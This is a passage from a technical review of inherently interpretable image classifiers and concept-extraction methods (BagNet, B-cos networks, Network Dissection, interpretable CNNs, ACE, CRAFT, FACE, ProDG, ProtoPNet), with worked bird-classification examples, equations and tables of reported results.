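The softmax gives "cardinal" a probability of 0.88. The red wing is bright on the cardinal heatmap even though it slightly favours the tanager. Since both scores are averages over the same patches, subtracting the tanager heatmap from the cardinal heatmap gives a map that averages to the cardinal's lead. The crest contributes more than the whole lead. We can calculate, without running the network again, that replacing the crest with a grey square that scored 0 for both classes would change the scores to 1 for the cardinal and 2 for the tanager, switching the prediction to the tanager.

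Real patches overlap, so one pixel affects several of them. Changes more than $q$ pixels apart, where $q$ is the patch width, have a joint effect equal to the sum of their separate effects. Within a patch, the network is as nonlinear as any other, so the prediction splits exactly into contributions from patches but not from smaller regions.

This restriction lowers accuracy less than one might expect. A 17-pixel patch covers about 0.6% of a 224 by 224 photograph, yet BagNet-17's top five guesses included the correct ImageNet label 80.5% of the time, about as often as those of AlexNet, the network that won the 2012 ImageNet challenge. BagNet-33 reached 87.6%. The best bag-of-features models from before deep learning reached about 75%. BagNets are slower than ResNet-50, processing about 155 images per second compared with 570, because they shrink the grid less.

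Brendel and Bethge also collected the highest-scoring patches for each class from the whole validation set. For the tench, a large fish, many of them showed human fingers against a greenish background, because anglers hold the fish up for the camera. Text was the main evidence for "book jacket", which explains why BagNet-33 gave that label to a photograph of a miniskirt with prominent lettering. It also labelled a picture of a cleaver "Granny Smith" because of patches showing the green edges of cucumber slices. Small patches help in cases like these because a viewer can see everything that produced a given score.

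### Do ordinary CNNs work the same way?

Brendel and Bethge argue that ordinary networks also rely largely on many weak local cues. The class scores of VGG-16, a widely used CNN, correlated with those of BagNet-9 at 0.70, BagNet-17 at 0.79 and BagNet-33 at 0.88. They treat these correlations only as a first hint, since two networks can agree for different reasons.

They then scrambled photographs with a texture-synthesis algorithm that roughly preserves local patterns but destroys the overall arrangement. People find many of the results hard to recognise, but VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. But the algorithm matches statistics of the network's own hidden activations, so the test is somewhat biased towards this outcome. The algorithm also fails for ResNets and DenseNets, two families of deeper networks, and Brendel and Bethge say nobody fully understands why.

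The interaction test is more convincing. It masks separate squares of an image one at a time and then all together, and compares the sum of the individual effects with the joint effect. In a BagNet the two are equal. VGG-16 came close to this when the squares were more than about 30 pixels apart, so the BagNet description fits it fairly well. The description fits deeper and more accurate networks less well, because they showed stronger interactions between the squares.

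Another experiment used BagNet heatmaps to choose which parts of an image to hide from other networks. After the 100 highest-ranked squares of 8 by 8 pixels were masked, ResNet-50's average probability for its leading class was 0.26 with BagNet-17's ranking, 0.38 with DeepLift's and 0.49 with that of integrated gradients. This suggests that BagNet-17 and ResNet-50 depend on similar regions. It is also another reason to distrust masking scores as a measure of faithfulness, because heatmaps made without any access to ResNet-50 beat two methods that had full access to it.

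In *Shape or Texture*, Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) estimated how many of the 2,048 features in the last layer encode an object's shape and how many encode its texture. They gave the networks pairs of images with the same object in different textures, or different objects in the same texture, and checked which features stayed correlated. ResNet-50 had 349 shape features and 692 texture features, while BagNet-9 had 276 and 841. The differences are in the expected direction but smaller than one might think. No feature of BagNet-9 can depend on an outline wider than 9 pixels, so its 276 "shape" features presumably respond to short edges and corners.

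Researchers have since questioned the idea that CNNs mainly recognise textures. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) suppressed shape, texture and colour in turn and found that CNNs relied mostly on local shape, although newer architectures and training methods reduced this reliance substantially. The result fits Brendel and Bethge's claim that CNNs use local evidence, but it suggests that this evidence need not be texture and that findings from VGG-16 may not hold for current models.

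### B-cos networks: one linear map per image

BagNet gives up any evidence that spans more than 33 pixels. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, kept the full receptive field and changed the neuron instead. An ordinary neuron's weighted sum, with inputs $x$ and weights $w$, equals $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert\cos(x,w)$. The cosine measures alignment. It is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. A B-cos neuron fixes the length of the weights at 1 (written $\hat w$) and multiplies by a further power of the cosine:

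$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=\hat w^{T}x\cdot|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}$$

With $B=1$ this is an ordinary weighted sum. With $B=2$, the usual choice, an input of length 1 produces an output of 0.81 if the cosine is 0.9 but only 0.09 if it is 0.3.

An ordinary neuron can raise its output by lengthening its weight vector, and the best direction for that vector is whichever separates the classes, even if it resembles neither class. A B-cos neuron's output can't exceed $\lVert x\rVert$, and it reaches that limit only when its weights point in the same direction as the input. Training raises the score of the correct class, which can reach its maximum only if the neurons in every layer reach theirs. The weights therefore turn towards patterns typical of the class. Böhle and his co-authors illustrated this with two clusters of points. When they moved one cluster, the best weights for a linear classifier detecting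 the other cluster changed direction, but the best weights for a B-cos classifier with a large $B$ kept pointing at the cluster it was meant to detect.

For any one image, the cosine is just a number, so the neuron acts as a weighted sum with weights $w(x)=|\cos(x,\hat w)|^{B-1}\,\hat w$. Take $\hat w=(0.8,\,0.6)$, $x=(4,\,3)$ and $B=2$. The two vectors are perfectly aligned, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5, of which the first input contributes $0.8\times4=3.2$ and the second $0.6\times3=1.8$. A layer of such neurons acts as a matrix $\widetilde W_j(a_j)$ on its input $a_j$, and matrices applied one after another multiply into a single matrix:

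$$f(x)=\widetilde W_L(a_L)\cdots\widetilde W_2(a_2)\,\widetilde W_1(x)\,x=W(x)\,x$$

Each row of $W(x)$ belongs to one class and has a weight for every colour channel of every pixel. Multiplying these weights by the pixel values gives contributions that add up exactly to the class score.

ReLU networks permit almost the same rewriting. For a given image they compute $W(x)x+b(x)$, where $W(x)$ is the gradient, so gradient × input would also be an exact decomposition if $b(x)$ were zero. The term $b(x)$ collects the effect of biases, constants that the layers add regardless of the input. It can be large. When Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, left the biases in small B-cos networks, they accounted for most of the gap between the top two classes under some common types of normalisation. B-cos CNNs therefore have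 none. (B-cos vision transformers still add a learned code for each position, so their sums are not quite complete.)

The other difference is that B-cos weights are easier to interpret. *B-cos GNNs* (2026) points out that a ReLU network's weights for a particular input generally have no alignment interpretation, even when the rewriting is exact. In a B-cos network, the row of weights for a class looks like the object itself. The networks take six input channels instead of three (red, green, blue and the complement of each) so that the row can show the object in colour and black pixels can contribute.

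### Accuracy and localisation

Böhle and colleagues tested the maps with the grid pointing game. They arranged nine photographs of different classes in a 3 by 3 grid and measured how much of the positive evidence for each class fell on the correct photograph. A map spread evenly over the grid would score 11%. The table shows ImageNet accuracy and localisation, both in per cent, for four of the networks in the 2023 paper.

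| Network | Ordinary accuracy | B-cos accuracy | Localisation, B-cos map | Localisation, integrated gradients on the B-cos network | Localisation, integrated gradients on the ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 70.4 | 69.0 | 85.6 | 59.2 | 21.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 75.9 | 90.2 | 57.5 | 26.9 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4 | 73.6 | 92.1 | 50.9 | 23.0 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 82.5 | 77.5 | 69.6 | 31.9 | 23.1 |

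Older architectures lost little accuracy when converted to B-cos networks. ConvNeXt, a more recent CNN whose designers had tuned its training carefully, lost more. The smallest vision transformer lost 10.3 points, while the largest lost less than 1. In 2022, Böhle, Fritz and Schiele also measured up to 60% more computing time. The exponent $B$ controls the trade-off between accuracy and localisation. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, raising $B$ from 1.25 to 2.5 improved localisation but lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

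The localisation gains are large, but the pointing game is an easy test of fine-grained explanation. It checks whether the evidence lies in the right ninth of the picture, so a method could score 100% without separating a bird's crest from its bill. The test also uses photographs that the network classified correctly and with the most confidence. Grad-CAM scores well on it too, with a much coarser map.

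Results on real images with small targets are more mixed. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) compared the maps with marked findings on X-rays. On one set of images, 13.2% of the built-in map's weight fell inside the marked areas, compared with 14.1% for Grad-CAM on an ordinary network. A B-cos variant designed to avoid artefacts raised this to 16.2%. However, the overlap between highlighted and marked areas was only 4.6% for that variant, against 15.6% for Grad-CAM. Overlap favours solid blobs over scattered pixels, so the higher score doesn't mean Grad-CAM is more faithful, but B-cos maps did not repeat their near-perfect pointing game results on these X-rays.

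### Converting pretrained networks

Training a large network from scratch takes a lot of compute, which limits the use of methods that require it. *B-cosification* (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024) instead converts an existing network. The network's first layer expects three colour channels, while a B-cos network also takes their complements, so the method halves each first-layer weight and gives the complementary channel the same value with the opposite sign. After the usual normalisation, the complement is exactly the negative of the original, so the two halves add up to the old result. The method keeps the ReLUs and the unnormalised weights, so the network's outputs are still unchanged at this point. It then sets $B$ to 2, deletes the biases, and trains the network further to recover the lost performance.

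On a small ResNet-18, localisation was 21.4% before conversion. It rose to 47.2% with $B=2$ and the biases kept, and to 87.6% once the biases were removed, so removing them matters as much as the alignment. Across twelve architectures, the converted networks were on average 2.5 percentage points more accurate than B-cos networks trained from scratch, and reached the same accuracy 5.2 times faster. Five of the twelve were more accurate than the ordinary networks they were converted from. But accuracy fell from 80.9% to 77.3% for the strongest starting network, a ResNet-50 with an improved training recipe.

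Arya and colleagues also converted CLIP, a model that matches images to written descriptions. Explaining the match between a whole image and a phrase such as "a photo of a cow" produced diffuse maps. The maps became sharp when the researchers gave more weight to the image regions most similar to the phrase. These sharper maps help locate the cow, but they explain the reweighted score rather than the one CLIP computes.

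Others have since adapted the design to more kinds of model. *B-cos LM* (2025) converts pretrained language models, and *Interpretable Diffusion Models with B-cos Networks* (2025) applies the design to image generators. *B-cos GNNs* applies it to graph networks, whose inputs are nodes and the links between them.

### What an exact sum leaves out

A BagNet can't use the arrangement of parts. In Brendel and Bethge's example, five unconnected wheels would give it more evidence for "bike" than a normal photograph of a bicycle. For birds, this matters whenever the distinguishing mark is a proportion. Birdwatchers tell a hairy woodpecker from a downy one largely by the length of its bill relative to its head, and if the bill and head don't fit into one 33-pixel patch, no term in the sum can reflect their relative length. *A Hybrid Fully Convolutional CNN-Transformer Model for Inherently Interpretable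 Disease Detection* (2025) restores long-range information by adding attention layers to a BagNet. On retinal photographs, the evidence maps of a sparse version matched marked lesions more precisely than the plain BagNet's. But attention passes information between distant locations, so a cell's number can again depend on more than the patch beneath it, as in CAM.

B-cos networks can use the arrangement of image parts, but their $W(x)$ depends on the whole image. In the example above, the second input contributed 1.8 to an output of 5. If it is set to zero, so that $x=(4,\,0)$, the cosine drops to 0.8 and the output to 2.56. The output falls by 2.44 rather than 1.8 because the first input's contribution also shrinks, from 3.2 to 2.56, even though its value is unchanged. The contributions account exactly for the score on this image, but they don't predict how the score would change if part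 of the image were different, whereas a BagNet heatmap does so for whole patches.

Exactness doesn't guarantee stability either. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* summarises attacks on ReLU networks in which a barely visible perturbation hardly changes the prediction but drastically changes the gradient × input map. In a ReLU network without biases, this map sums exactly to the output, so the contributions can shift to different pixels while their sum remains correct.

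Contributions that add up exactly to the prediction can still be confusing. Some B-cos networks in the 2023 study drew large positive contributions for every class from the edge of the photograph, then used the object to subtract evidence from the wrong classes. The resulting maps were accurate, but their bright borders gave viewers no information about the object. Subtracting the average map over all classes removed the borders, and Böhle and colleagues later changed the training targets so that networks relied on positive evidence from the object instead.

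The most important limitation for fine-grained recognition is that the sum shows where the evidence is and how much there is but, like a Grad-CAM map, not what it means. BagNet's small patches limit what a bright area can mean, but whether its heatmaps help people judge a prediction is a separate question, which the HIVE experiments tested. With B-cos networks, one can draw $W(x)$ for a single internal neuron and compare the images that activate it most. In 2022, Böhle and colleagues found neurons for wheels, faces and eyes this way, and several for watermarks.

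More recent work combines these exact sums with concepts or prototypes. *FaCT* (2025) inserts sparse autoencoders between B-cos layers to re-express a layer's features as a larger set of rarely active ones. It treats each new feature as a concept, then uses the linear maps to trace which pixels activated the concept and how much the concept added to the class score. *COMIX* (2025) combines B-cos encoders with prototypes, which are learned examples that the network compares with parts of new images. *This actually looks like that* (2024) gives prototypes the small receptive field of a BagNet.

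## Interpretable CNN and CRAFT: object parts in filters and activations

To explain that a network recognised a cardinal by its crest, one needs something inside the network that represents crests. Researchers have tried training each filter to respond to a single object part. They have also searched the activations of already trained networks for recurring patterns.

### Network Dissection: matching filters to labelled concepts

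Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, measured how well the filters of ordinary CNNs already match concepts that people have names for. They merged several image collections into one, Broden, with labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. They ran every image through a network and found, for each filter, the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions. Enlarging the feature map to the size of the image and keeping only the positions above that level gives the filter's region $M_k(x)$ in image $x$. With $L_c(x)$ for the area labelled as concept $c$, the score is the intersection over union (IoU):

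$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

If a filter's regions cover 300 pixels in total, the beaks cover 200, and 100 pixels belong to both, the score is 100/400, or 0.25. Bau and colleagues counted a filter as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, since two regions of equal size reach it by sharing about 8% of their area. But the networks ranked in the same order at other thresholds.

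Human raters also checked Network Dissection's labels for an AlexNet trained to recognise places. In the last convolutional layer, raters agreed with an earlier human description for 194 of the 256 filters. For these 194, they accepted Network Dissection's label 71% of the time and a description written by a person 91% of the time. In the first layer, they accepted the human descriptions 82% of the time but Network Dissection's labels only 37% of the time, because Broden has few labels for simple patterns.

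Individual filters match nameable concepts far more often than random mixtures of filters do. Bau and colleagues tested this by treating the 256 activations at each position as a vector and rotating it at random. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The next layer can undo such a rotation, so the network's predictions need not change. Two networks can therefore classify equally well even though one has far fewer filters that people can name.

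Many filters still respond to several things. In *Neural Network Interpretation via Fine-Grained Textual Summarization*, Guo, Anderson and colleagues (2019) found this in networks trained on CUB, where one filter, for example, detects both blue heads and black heads. If a second filter responds only to blue heads, the two filters' responses together show whether a head is blue or black, which the first filter's name or heatmap alone would not.

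### The interpretable CNN: training filters to respond to one part

Zhang, Wu and Zhu (2017), in *Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks*, tried to prevent such mixtures during training. They gave each filter in the top convolutional layers an extra loss, which needs no part labels and pushes the filter to respond to one part of one category, at one place in the image.

The loss compares the filter's $n$ by $n$ feature map with a set of templates. There is one positive template $T_\mu$ for each cell $\mu$ where the part might be, and one negative template $T^-$ for images that don't contain the part:

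$$T_\mu(i,j)=\tau\max\Big(1-\beta\,\frac{\lVert[i,j]-\mu\rVert_1}{n},\,-1\Big),\qquad T^-(i,j)=-\tau$$

The distance $\lVert[i,j]-\mu\rVert_1$ is the number of steps along rows and columns, and Zhang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 4. On a 4 by 4 map, with $\tau=1$ for simplicity, a positive template is 1 at its centre, 0 one step away and −1 everywhere else. The fit is the sum of the cell-by-cell products of the map and the template. If the filter's only response is a 6 at the cardinal's head, the template centred there gives a fit of 6. If the filter also responds with a 5 at the feet, the fit drops to 1. The negative template fits best when the filter has no response anywhere on the map.

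The templates also act as masks. For each image, the network selects the positive template centred on the filter's strongest response, multiplies the map by it, and sets negative values to zero. This keeps the response at the feet from reaching the next layer.

The loss is the negative mutual information between the feature maps and the templates:

$$\mathrm{Loss}_f=-\sum_T p(T)\sum_x p(x\mid T)\log\frac{p(x\mid T)}{p(x)},\qquad p(x\mid T)=\frac{1}{Z_T}\exp\Big(\sum_{i,j}x_{ij}T_{ij}\Big)$$

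Here $x$ is a feature map, $p(T)$ is a fixed prior and $Z_T$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Mutual information measures how much information the map gives about which template applies, so it is high when each map fits one template well and the others badly. Zhang and colleagues rewrite the loss to show that reducing it lowers uncertainty about whether the image belongs to the filter's category and about where in the image the part is. In practice, they assign each filter to the category that activates it most. The loss then favours a single compact activation peak on images of that category and no activation on all other images. The usual classification loss trains the network at the same time.

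"Interpretable Convolutional Neural Networks" evaluates filters with two measures. Part interpretability uses the 0.5% activation level from Network Dissection, but counts a filter as detecting a labelled part in an image only if their overlap exceeds 0.2. The filter's score is the share of images in which it detects its best-matching part. Location stability is based on the standard deviation, across images, of the distance between the filter's peak and a landmark such as the head or tail, divided by the image diagonal. This deviation should be small if the filter always finds the same part. The table shows how both measures and the accuracy (in per cent) changed from the ordinary to the interpretable network. Part interpretability is for six animal categories in the Pascal VOC Part collection, and the other columns are for CUB.

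| Network | Part interpretability | Deviation of location | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.150 → 0.070 | 95.6 → 95.4 |
| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.148 → 0.065 | 97.3 → 96.0 |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.148 → 0.073 | 97.2 → 95.8 |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.137 → 0.076 | 98.9 → 96.5 |

The mask and the loss force one peak per image, so some improvement is unsurprising. But the loss doesn't specify a part or tie the peak to a landmark, so the steadier distances are good evidence that each filter learned to respond to a particular region of the animal.

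Interpretable filters lowered accuracy modestly, except in networks trained to distinguish several categories, where they raised it. On the six Pascal VOC animal categories with a softmax output, accuracy rose from 81.9% to 88.0% for VGG-M and from 89.7% to 91.6% for VGG-16. Zhang and colleagues suggest that clear filters early in training make later learning easier. They did not test residual networks, whose skip connections mix the patterns of different filters.

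The networks in the CUB column only had to tell birds from other images, so these experiments didn't test fine-grained classification between species. The part labels were also coarse. For birds in Pascal VOC, Zhang and colleagues merged the beak and eyes into "head", so a filter for bills and a filter for crests would both count as head detectors. The loss also assumes that categories don't share parts. *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (2019), a later version of the work, states this assumption explicitly and argues that a dog's eyes and a cat's eyes appear in different surroundings. The assumption is much less plausible for 200 bird species, since a cardinal's red wing looks very like a summer tanager's. Zhang and colleagues had already named shared parts as a task for future work in 2017.

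### ACE and CRAFT: extracting concepts from a finished network

Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) left the network unchanged in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*. Their method, ACE, takes about 50 images of one class and cuts each into segments at three resolutions, to capture textures, parts and whole objects. It enlarges every segment to the network's input size and records the activations in one layer. It then clusters segments with similar activations, discards outliers, and treats each remaining cluster as a concept.

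ACE ranks the concepts with an earlier score called TCAV, the share of the class's images whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly towards the concept. For "basketball", the players' jerseys ranked above the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images of that class and found a jersey in 48 of them.

ACE can assign a segment to only one cluster, even if it shows a crest in front of some twigs. Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, replaced the clustering with a factorisation that allows mixtures. CRAFT collects all the images that the network labels "cardinal", including its mistakes, because the aim is to explain the network and not the correct labels. It takes random crops, enlarges them, and averages each channel's activations over all positions. The results form a matrix $A$ with a row for each crop and a column for each channel. Non-negative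 matrix factorisation (NMF) then approximates $A$ by the product of two smaller matrices without negative entries:

$$\min_{U\ge0,\;W\ge0}\ \tfrac12\lVert A-UW^{T}\rVert^2$$

Each row of $W^T$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the amounts of the concepts in one crop. Fel and colleagues used 25 concepts per class. Here is a tiny case with three channels, which respond to red, to pointed shapes and to bark, and three crops, which show a crest, some twigs, and a crest in front of twigs:

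$$\begin{pmatrix}4&2&0\\0&1&3\\2&2&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The first concept, (2, 1, 0), is red and pointed, like a crest. The second, (0, 1, 3), is bark with some points, like twigs. The third crop contains one unit of each. Both concepts use the channel for pointed shapes, so no single filter could have represented either. CRAFT shows the viewer the crops with the most of each concept, and the viewer has to work out what those crops have in common.

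Before CRAFT, a method called ICE used NMF to factorise the feature maps of the last convolutional layer (Behzadi-Khormouji and Oramas, 2023, *FICNN*). Fel and colleagues added three things in CRAFT.

**Importance.** CRAFT multiplies the amount of each concept by a random number $M_i$ between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs the rest of the network and records the class score $Y$. A concept's importance is its total Sobol index, the share of the variance in $Y$ that would remain on average if all the other concepts were held fixed:

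$$S_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{M_{\sim i}}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{M_i}(Y\mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

Suppose the cardinal score is the sum of the first two channels. One unit of the crest concept then adds 3 to the score and one unit of the twig concept adds 1, so for the third crop $Y=3M_1+M_2$. The variances of the two terms are in the ratio 9 to 1, so their Sobol indices are 0.9 and 0.1. The index has no sign, so a concept that lowered the score by 1 per unit would also get 0.1. On 100,000 ImageNet images, removing concepts in the order of their Sobol indices reduced the class score faster than removing them in TCAV order.

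Near the output, a network merges the different appearances of a class, so a concept extracted there may be a blend. CRAFT can decompose such a concept recursively by taking the 10% of crops where it is strongest and factorising their activations at an earlier layer. If a "head" concept mixed crests with black faces, this might separate them.

**Concept heatmaps.** For a new photograph, CRAFT keeps the concepts fixed and solves an optimisation problem to find the non-negative amounts of them that together best reproduce the photograph's activations. It computes the gradients of these amounts from the conditions that any solution must satisfy (implicit differentiation). Grad-CAM or another heatmap method can then explain the amount of one concept instead of the class score, though the resulting map has that method's weaknesses.

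Fel and colleagues demonstrate CRAFT on a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon. A ResNet-50 labelled the image "shovel", and the two most influential concepts CRAFT found were dirt and ski trousers, which people often wear in photographs of snow shovelling. These concepts suggest why the model made the mistake and how the training data might be changed.

### CRAFT's tests with people

Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations helped people learn to predict a network's output on new images. Each score below is the accuracy of people who had seen explanations divided by the accuracy of people who had seen none, so a score of 1 means the explanations didn't help.

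| Explanation | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Kit fox or red fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 1.38 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| CRAFT with heatmaps | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT did very well on huskies and wolves, where the task was to detect a bias in the network. In the second of three sessions, its users predicted 97.3% of the outputs correctly, compared with 66.2% for people without explanations. On leaves, it barely beat plain gradients. On foxes, where the task was to understand difficult mistakes between two similar species, no method helped, and people who saw CRAFT's explanations did worse than people who saw none, which is discouraging for fine-grained recognition. The groups were small, with 32, 32 and 22 people in the full CRAFT condition. Fel and colleagues describe recruiting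 participants only for ACE and CRAFT, so the heatmap scores apparently come from an earlier study with other participants.

A separate experiment tested whether the concepts were coherent. In each trial, 36 machine-learning experts and 37 other people saw five crops from one class, four with the same concept and one with another, and tried to find the odd one out. The experts succeeded 70.2% of the time and the others 61.1%, against 20% by chance. With sub-concepts from the recursive step, the figures rose to 74.8% and 67.0%, though the experts' improvement was not statistically significant. When asked whether a crop fitted better with its concept or its sub-concept, both groups chose the sub-concept about three times in four.

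A coherent set of images may not have an obvious name. In Ghorbani and colleagues' tests of ACE, people picked the odd one out of six images 99% of the time, but on average only 56% of them described a concept with the most common word for it or a synonym. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that some of CRAFT's concepts are hard to label and that this leaves room for confirmation bias.

### ProDG: generated examples instead of training images

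CRAFT needs many images from the class it explains, which hospitals and banks often can't share. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz et al., 2026) instead uses FLUX, a text-to-image model, to generate examples of what a trained classifier responds to.

ProDG first looks for a rotation of the classifier's channels that separates concepts. Suppose two channels both respond to crests, with activations of (3, 3), and their weights in the score for the cardinal class are (2, 1), so the score is 9. Rotating both the activations and the weights by 45 degrees gives about (4.24, 0) and (2.12, −0.71). The score is still 9, but only one channel now responds. ProDG measures this concentration as purity, which is a channel's activation at the position where it responds most strongly, divided by the length of the vector of all the channels' activations there. In the example, purity rises from 0.71 to 1.

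For each rotated channel, ProDG also learns an input to FLUX, starting from the class name whose generated pictures gave that channel the highest purity. It alternates between adjusting the rotation and adjusting these inputs to make the generated pictures purer, with extra terms that keep them varied and close to the original wording. To explain a prediction, it selects the channels that contributed most to the class score and shows a few generated pictures for each, with a box around the relevant region. The ranking treats negative averages of the rotated activations as zero, which is questionable because the classifier still uses them.

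In the user study, people saw an image and two explanations, one built from the classes that activated the network most strongly and one from random classes, and chose the better match. The study compared ProDG with EPIC and InfoDisent, two related methods that show crops of real images. On ImageNet, people chose correctly 73% of the time with ProDG, 57% with EPIC and 59% with InfoDisent. Accuracy was lower on CUB, which Borycki and colleagues attribute to the similarity of the species. When people ranked the methods by how well they reflected the network's decision, ProDG had the best average rank (1.85, against 1.95 and 2.20 for the others), but the difference between ProDG and EPIC was not significant. Borycki and colleagues don't state how many people took part, and each person judged only three images from each dataset. People without access to the network can judge whether an explanation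 seems plausible, but not whether it reflects the network's decision.

The method is also limited by what FLUX can generate. Borycki and colleagues acknowledge that specialised fields would need their own image generators, which require training images.

### Does the network use these concepts?

CRAFT will divide any class into 25 concepts, whether or not the network has anything corresponding to 25 separate parts. A concept that looks tidy may therefore be a product of the factorisation. Suppose every crop of a cardinal showed both crest and twigs, in different proportions. The same matrix then has at least two exact factorisations:

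$$\begin{pmatrix}4&3&3\\2&3&6\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\1&2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0\\0&1&3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}4&3&3\\2&3&6\end{pmatrix}$$

One factorisation yields a crest concept and a twig concept, while the other yields two concepts that each mix crest and twig. The activations provide no basis for choosing between them. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that NMF solutions may not be unique, but report that their results varied little between runs. This suggests that chance has little effect on the results, although an algorithm can reach the same arbitrary solution every time.

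The concepts found also depend on the algorithm. *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation* (Fel, Boutin and colleagues, 2023) shows that ACE, CRAFT and several other methods all approximate the same matrix $A$ by a product of two matrices, with different constraints on the factors. ACE's clustering assigns each segment to one concept, NMF forbids negative values, and principal component analysis (PCA) requires the concepts to be perpendicular. On a ResNet-50, PCA reproduced the activations best, with a relative error of 0.54, compared with 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for clustering. But its concepts changed the most when extracted from different subsets of the images, with an instability score of 0.38, compared with 0.14 for NMF and 0.08 for clustering. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) likewise describes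 unsupervised methods as differing only in their constraints. People choose those constraints partly because the results are easy to interpret, which is not evidence that the network works that way.

Two results from Fel and colleagues show that CRAFT's concepts depend on the network and affect its output, so CRAFT doesn't merely sort photographs by appearance. When they ran CRAFT on a network with random weights, the concepts for "chain saw" reflected mainly colour. Removing important concepts from a trained network also lowers the class score. But removing a blend of crest and twigs would lower the cardinal score too, so the deletion test can't establish that the network treats the crest as a unit.

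In *FACE*, Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025) took images that a ResNet-34 classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's approximation $UW^T$. For the class "train", accuracy fell from 100% to 40%, so the concepts had left out something that the prediction depended on. NMF minimises the error in the activations, but the same error changes the class score more in a channel with a larger weight. For example, an error of 0.1 in a channel with a weight of 50 changes the score by 5.

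Their remedy, FACE, adds a penalty for changing the predictions. With $h$ for the part of the network after the activations, it minimises:

$$\tfrac12\lVert A-UW^{T}\rVert^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(h(A)\,\|\,h(UW^{T})\big)$$

The KL term measures the difference between the class probabilities before and after the replacement. FACE kept every prediction in the comparison correct, and some of its explanations differed from CRAFT's. For "rabbit", CRAFT ranked the head first, while FACE ranked the body fur first. For "grey hair", CRAFT highlighted the hair and FACE highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues take FACE's version to be what the network relies on, but an explanation can preserve the predictions without showing what the network relies on. For example, both factorisations of the cardinal matrix above reproduce the activations exactly, so both have a KL term of zero. FACE has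 no user study either, and Bhusal and colleagues say the extra term's effect on people's understanding is unknown.

ProDG's unchanged accuracy shows that its rotation loses no information, but not that it found the right channels. Every rotation preserves information, including the random ones with which Bau and colleagues removed 80% of the concept detectors. Unchanged accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee faithfulness, as Borycki and colleagues claim it does.

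This objection largely doesn't apply to the interpretable CNN, because its later layers receive only the masked responses of the filters it presents as parts. What those filters detect is still open to interpretation, since a crest detector and a face detector could get the same overlap score for "head".

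## ProtoPNet: classifying by likeness to parts of training images

Concepts that a method extracts from a trained network may not be units that the network uses. The prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, avoids part of this problem because it classifies an image only by comparing it with prototypes, learned vectors that each represent part of a training image. In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) modelled it on how ornithologists and radiologists justify a judgement, by pointing to a feature and naming the typical case it resembles. To explain the label "cardinal", ProtoPNet might show the crest in the new photograph beside a crest from a training photograph, with a score for how well they match.

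An earlier network by some of the same researchers used prototypes of whole images. It needed a decoder to turn vectors back into pictures, and the decoder could not produce realistic prototypes for natural photographs. ProtoPNet needs no decoder because each prototype is identical to a latent patch of a training image, so the corresponding part of that image can be shown.

### From latent patches to a class score

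Chen and colleagues added two layers of 1 by 1 filters to each of six standard backbones pretrained on ImageNet. The last layer ends in a sigmoid function, which keeps every feature between 0 and 1. The output is a 7 by 7 grid of 49 latent patches, each with 128, 256 or 512 features. A prototype has the same number of features as a latent patch. Each class has 10 prototypes, so the network for the 200 species in CUB has 2,000, and it compares each prototype with all 49 patches.

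For a latent patch $z$ and a prototype $p$, the network computes the squared distance $d^2=\lVert z-p\rVert^2$ and converts it into a similarity:

$$s=\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero when the two vectors are identical. The similarity rises steeply for very close matches and is almost flat for poor ones. It is about 0.1 at a squared distance of 10, 0.7 at 1 and 4.6 at 0.01.

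The 49 similarities for one prototype form its similarity map, which the network can enlarge into a heatmap. For classification, it keeps only the largest of the 49 (max pooling). A prototype can therefore match anywhere in the photograph, and two good matches count no more than one. The score for class $c$ is a weighted sum over all the prototypes, with no added constant:

$$S_c=\sum_j w_{c,j}\,s_j$$

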